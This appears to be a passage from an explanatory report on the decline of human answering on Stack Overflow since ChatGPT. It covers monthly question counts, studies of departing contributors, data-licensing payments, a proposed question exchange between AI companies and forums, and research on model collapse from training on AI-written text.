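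Obsolete answers that keep their lead through old votes are a harder case, because the worse answer has more votes. The Stanford team's rule would drop a pair while the older answer leads and include it, correctly labeled, if the newer answer overtook it. Applied to Stack Overflow, the rule would therefore prevent some of the harm from obsolete answers, though it was designed for another purpose.

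With more data, the reward model stopped relying on length because many pairs contradicted a preference for it. More data would not help in the same way if most readers keep voting for the old method, because few pairs would contradict that preference.

Insecure code raises a similar problem. Someone who copies an answer can see whether the program runs, and upvotes it if it does, but a security hole usually has no visible effect until somebody attacks it. Votes therefore reward working code but give little information about whether it is safe. A company training a model to program can run the code, scan it for known weaknesses, and give those results more weight than the votes. To measure the harm done by the archive's obsolete and insecure answers, researchers could train one copy of a model with them and one without, then compare the code each produces.

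## Measurements of human answering since ChatGPT, and payments for it

People now add very little to the archives whose votes were used to train reward models. Cornelißen's monthly figures for Stack Overflow come from a public query of the site's database.

| Month | New questions | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | – |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 | −47% |
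| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | −59% |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | −40% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −5% |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Older months have had more time to lose some, so the real fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts show. The counts for recent months will also shrink. The trade site PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by late October the database had 1,175 for that month. The monthly count seems to be levelling off at about 1,000, but that may only be because some of the newest questions haven't been deleted yet.

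The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month had almost halved before ChatGPT existed, falling by about 7% a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* also dates the start of the decline to around 2014. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* reports that around 2020, developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. Many commenters on the forum Hacker News blame the decline on Stack Overflow closing questions quickly and being harsh to beginners. If the number had kept falling by 7% a year, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, but it received about 1% of that.

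### Comparisons with other sites

To test whether ChatGPT caused the steeper fall in Stack Overflow posting after November 2022, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with question-and-answer sites whose users were less likely to switch to it. Some of those users, in China and Russia, could not easily get ChatGPT. Others asked about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to these sites, and the gap grew to about 25% within six months, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*.

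The researchers found no change in the votes posts received, which suggests that ChatGPT replaced good posts as well as poor ones. Helic and Santos, in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), found that the remaining questions had become harder. The two findings are compatible, because votes reflect whether readers found a post useful, and an easy question can be very useful.

Burtch et al. (2023) compared Stack Overflow's activity between October 2022 and March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. This accounts for the usual dip at Christmas but not for the decline already under way. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) added Reddit's developer communities, which showed no decline. The comparison with Reddit shows that some communities lost far more activity than others. It does not measure ChatGPT's total effect, because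 Reddit's users had the same access to ChatGPT as Stack Overflow's.

Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected Reddit. A chatbot can explain an error message, but it is a poorer replacement for talking to other programmers. Reddit also allows opinion questions and is less strict about duplicates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of social ties.

These studies measured ChatGPT's early effect, and the later fall was much larger. By December 2024, the number of questions was about 81% below the level that the old 7% decline would have produced. Nobody can measure the later effect in the same way, because few unaffected sites remain for comparison. People in China and Russia have capable chatbots of their own, and AI models are now very good at mathematics. Stack Overflow's annual survey found that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in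 2025, so AI is the most plausible cause of most of the later fall. Some of AI's effect may be indirect, since questions are answered more slowly on a site with fewer visitors, which gives the remaining visitors another reason to leave.

### Who stopped answering

Bénabou and Tirole's theory suggests that experts may lose part of their reward once readers can't tell their answers from a chatbot's. In the working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling*, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland calls this blurring "signal compression" and looks for its effects in the records of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months.

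According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), less established contributors tended to leave first. Their rate of departure did not increase, but the rate among high-reputation contributors did, so the gap between the groups steadily closed. Ching argues that high-reputation contributors have invested the most in their knowledge and lose the most when a chatbot's answer looks the same as theirs.

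The timing fits Ching's explanation, but experts might also have left because there were fewer interesting questions to answer. To separate the explanations, a researcher could compare subjects in which chatbots write convincing answers but people still ask many questions with subjects in which people now ask few. If Ching is right, experts should leave both kinds of subject.

Another 2026 study, by Du, Li and colleagues, found the opposite pattern in seven Stack Exchange communities. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, newcomers to the sites whose questions AI handles best became little more than half as likely to be active a year later, while regulars' activity hardly changed. The two studies cover different sites and group people differently, which may explain the disagreement.

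A selection effect may also explain part of the fall among newcomers. Before ChatGPT, many people arrived with a basic question, returned with a harder one and eventually began to answer. If people now take basic questions to a chatbot, those who still come to the site may have one unusual problem and no reason to return. The share who stay would then fall, and the site would lose future answerers, even if no individual had become less loyal.

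Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, reported that people who used to ask questions on Stack Overflow had begun to answer more. They studied the site for one year before ChatGPT's release and one year after. Among people with at least ten posts in the first year, they called those whose posts were at least 80% questions "consumers" and those whose posts were at least 80% answers "producers". The consumer group therefore excluded people who only read the site. About 95% of users had too few posts to classify.

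The researchers extended each group's earlier trend and measured how far its later behaviour departed from it.

| Immediate change at ChatGPT's release | Consumers | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per user | −0.054 | No significant change |
| Answers per user | +0.175 | −0.216 |
| Share of answers that askers accepted | −2.0 percentage points | +2.3 percentage points |

The rise in consumers' answers is mostly misleading. Of the consumers who answered at all, 4,506 stopped after ChatGPT's release, 2,802 continued and only 611 started. Those who continued wrote about as many answers as before (2.75 each, compared with 2.77). Those who stopped had written only 1.83 each, so their departure raised the average among those still answering. If these averages cover the whole year, the group's total output fell by about 43%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that departures contributed to the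 rise. Their suggestion that AI released a hidden willingness to help can apply only to the 611 who started.

They also found signs that consumers were using AI. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measured how similar people's answers were to its replies. Consumers' answers became slightly more similar after the release, while producers' answers hardly changed. Similarity doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, since two people may explain the same fix in the same technical words.

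The falling acceptance rate of consumers' answers fits the idea that they were posting unchecked AI text. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained errors, though models have since improved a lot. The rate may also have fallen because askers came to prefer established answerers. The study has no comparison site, and its second year includes Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers and the moderators' strike, either of which could have changed who posted and which posts survived.

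Kim and colleagues also conclude that producers increasingly ask about new topics. Of the questions producers asked, 3.34% had a subject tag that first appeared after ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.90% of consumers' questions. But no such tag could exist before the release, so these figures can show that producers differed from consumers but not that producers changed.

### Stack Overflow's reply

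On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to headlines about its question count with a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Its senior vice president of community wrote that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers.

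The post is right that an archive can remain useful after people stop adding to it. Someone who gets a correct answer from an AI assistant may be relying on a Stack Overflow post they never saw. But software changes, and a post from 2019 can't describe a library released in 2026. The survey over-represents people who still pay attention to Stack Overflow, since the company recruits respondents largely through its own channels. Users asked fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind in September, so the number of advanced ones must be small.

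The company's plans depend less and less on volunteers answering strangers. It sells Stack Internal, which organises a company's own knowledge for its staff and its AI tools. It has brought back Developer Story, a profile that shows a programmer's work to employers and could give experts a reason to keep contributing. It has launched a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share solutions and check one another's. Agents there make more use of reusable plans and short notes on what they have learned than of questions and answers, according to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*.

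### Who pays for human answers

AI companies pay Stack Overflow for its content, which it says they use to train models and to look up answers. In 2024 it announced agreements giving Google and OpenAI access to the site's posts through a paid data connection, but it did not publish the price of either. OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT. The people who wrote the posts get no money. They published under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the writer and share any adapted version on the same terms.

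Some contributors protested. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, cite a moderator strike and vandalized content as visible signs of a rift between the company and its community. A contributor who is happy to help strangers for free may object when someone else sells that help.

Reddit has disclosed more because it had to inform investors before going public. In its February 2024 filing, it reported that the data licences it had signed that January were worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years, and that it expected at least $66.4 million of this in 2024. Reuters reported that Google alone was paying about $60 million a year. The money goes to Reddit, whose terms of use let it license what its users write.

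The filing counted more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments, so sharing the $203 million equally would pay about 1.2 cents for each. Payments this small could do more harm than good, since low pay reduced free contributions at Zhihu. A site could instead concentrate the money on the answers that buyers use most, but it would need to measure that use, and people would have a reason to fake it.

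Website owners can also charge crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a trial service called Pay per Crawl. The site's owner sets one price per page request and chooses whether to charge each crawler, block it or let it in free. A crawler that is charged receives a message stating the price and gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. At a tenth of a cent per request, 1,000 paid requests would earn the owner a dollar.

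Under a charge per request, pages that crawlers fetch often earn more, whether or not their content is correct. A company that copies a page once and uses it in training for years pays only once. Answer engines may fetch a page again whenever somebody asks about it, so the income from them is closer to actual use.

Some answer engines offer publishers a share of their revenue instead. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a subscription costing $5 a month, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. It set aside $42.5 million to start the scheme, which bases payments on visits by people, citations in search answers and actions by AI agents. Like the crawler fees, this money goes to whoever owns the site. Quora+ divided subscription revenue among writers, but a forum that joined a scheme such as Perplexity's would have to decide whether to pay its contributors.

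AI companies pay the writer directly when they hire experts to produce training data. Mercor, an American company that recruits these experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 of them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That averages about $50 a day per expert, or 35 minutes of work. Edelman estimated that a new Researcher on Google Answers earned $7.61 an hour.

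AI companies pay more for a human answer than any of the sites did, and they can ask for exactly the material their models lack. But the answers usually stay private, so later readers can't find, correct or vote on them. Two companies may each pay a chemist to answer the same question, when both could have used one answer on a public site.

### Sending an AI system's hard questions to a forum

An AI company could also give a forum questions in return for answers. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, worked out how such an exchange might run without money. They argue that volunteers would trust a forum less if it took payments for answers they had written for free, and that a forum that came to depend on an AI company might start to serve the company's interests. Stack Overflow already sells its archive, so its volunteers may object to the sale of their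 answers even if no money is paid for new questions.

The exchange repeats every round, which in the simulation lasts a week:

1. The AI company gathers questions that its model seems unable to answer well.
2. It sends the forum a small selection, up to 100, because the full list would reveal its model's weaknesses to competitors.
3. The forum publishes those it wants, up to 50, using a rule that it keeps secret.
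4. People answer, and the company learns from both the answers and the forum's choices.

The company wants questions that are difficult for its model, while the forum wants questions that people will read. Fono and colleagues measured the forum's benefit by how many views a question received, and difficulty by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives each successive word a probability of one in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20.

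One study used about 396,000 questions posted on five Stack Exchange sites between July 2024 and July 2025, nearly 80% of them from Stack Overflow. It calculated perplexity with three freely available models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Perplexity and views were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.064), so a company that sent only the questions it found hardest would often send questions the forum did not want.

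The company can choose better questions by learning which ones the forum accepts. Suppose one question has a perplexity of 1,000 and a 10% chance of acceptance, while another has a perplexity of 400 and a 60% chance. On average, the harder question is worth 100 to the company and the easier one 240. In the simulation, the company started with no knowledge of the forum's rule and re-estimated these chances every 13 weeks from the forum's past decisions. The forum used a model trained to recognise questions likely to attract many views, and rejected most of the questions it received.

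| How the company chooses its 100 questions | Company's benefit, as a share of the ideal | Forum's benefit, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Highest perplexity multiplied by chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 59–70% |

The ranges cover the three models. In the ideal case, both sides reveal everything and choose the set of questions that maximizes the company's benefit multiplied by the forum's. Multiplying discourages lopsided deals, since benefits of 3 and 3 give 9 while benefits of 4 and 1 give only 4. Computing the best set exactly takes too long, so Fono and colleagues used three shortcuts and compared each side's benefit from the exchange with the best that side got from any of them. The two sides' best results came from different shortcuts and could not both happen at once, so the percentages probably understate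 how close the exchange comes to the ideal.

Both sides benefited in every case when the company took the forum's wishes into account. This is the most useful result, because a company acting purely in its own interest would learn to send questions the forum likes. The forum doesn't have to reveal its rule, and it can reject a whole batch it considers unfair.

But the simulation did not include any answering. Its questions had already appeared on Stack Exchange, with known view counts. Nobody tested whether volunteers would answer questions they knew came from an AI company, and no model learned from an answer. Perplexity measures only the question, and can be high because the question is garbled. Fono and colleagues assume that moderation keeps such cases rare, but in a real exchange the questions would come from chatbot users before any moderator had seen them. Those users might not want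 their questions made public.

Their model also adds up the value of each question separately, so ten versions of the same problem count ten times. View counts are a weak guide to what a forum now needs, since a question can attract thousands of readers and no answer. Fifty questions a week was less than 1% of the simulated sites' traffic, but it would equal about 22% of the questions Stack Overflow received in September 2026, so the exchange would soon supply a large part of the site's questions.

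The exchange solves a shortage of questions, but Ching's findings suggest that Stack Overflow may also be short of experts willing to answer. Harder questions might bring them back, because some volunteers answer mainly out of interest. A forum could easily test this by publishing a few dozen such questions, labelled as coming from an AI company, alongside ordinary ones of similar difficulty, and comparing how many good answers each group received.

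### Training on text that AI wrote

When people write less, a company can train on text written by its own or another company's models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this can make a model's output worse. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next version on that text alone, and repeated this. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

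When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular software fault, and a model learns to reproduce these proportions perfectly. If it then writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fault. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about the fault, and neither can any later model trained the same way. Question-and-answer archives are valuable partly because they describe so many rare faults.

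However, companies rarely throw away the human text they already have. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined whether it matters if new AI-written data replaces the old data in each round or is added to it. They proved that it does for linear regression, a simple statistical model, and found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models.

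In their proof, each model makes a random error because it learns from a limited amount of noisy data, and the next model learns from what it produced. If each round replaces the data, every model adds a full new error to the one it inherited, so the expected squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If each round adds an equal batch to the pile, the batch in round n is only 1/n of the total, so it shifts the model by only 1/n of its own error. Squared errors then add up like this:

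1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds, the expected squared error is ten times the original with replacement but only 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times the original, no matter how many rounds follow.

This is reassuring about knowledge that people have already written down, since Stack Overflow's old answers remain in the accumulated data. It does not help with new software, because the proof assumes that the truth stays the same from one round to the next, and a new version of a programming tool can make an old answer wrong. Cornelißen makes the same point about Stack Overflow, where hardly any public material on new frameworks now appears, and considers it an open question whether documentation and code can make up for the loss.

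Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't necessarily make AI-written text as good as human text. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that in their mathematical setting even 1% of AI-written data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. More data averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by a fixed proportion of the data. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors grow over successive rounds, not whether they shrink towards zero with more data.

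A company can avoid much of the problem by checking AI-written text before using it. If a model writes 100 programs and 30 pass their tests, training on those 30 gives the next model better examples than the first model's average work. According to Microsoft's 2024 report on its Phi-4 model, about 40% of the text in the model's main training stage was AI-written, some of it built from human questions collected from websites and forums. Microsoft had a model answer each question several times, then dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed and as too hard or unclear if none did.

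Tests can replace a human expert only where a computer can run them. A program can pass every test and still fail on a customer's old server. People used to post such problems on Stack Overflow and mark the answer that worked. Now they describe them to chatbots, so chatbot companies have plenty of questions. A company can tell that its first answer failed if the user comes back with another error message, but if the user leaves, it can't tell whether the last answer worked or the user gave up.
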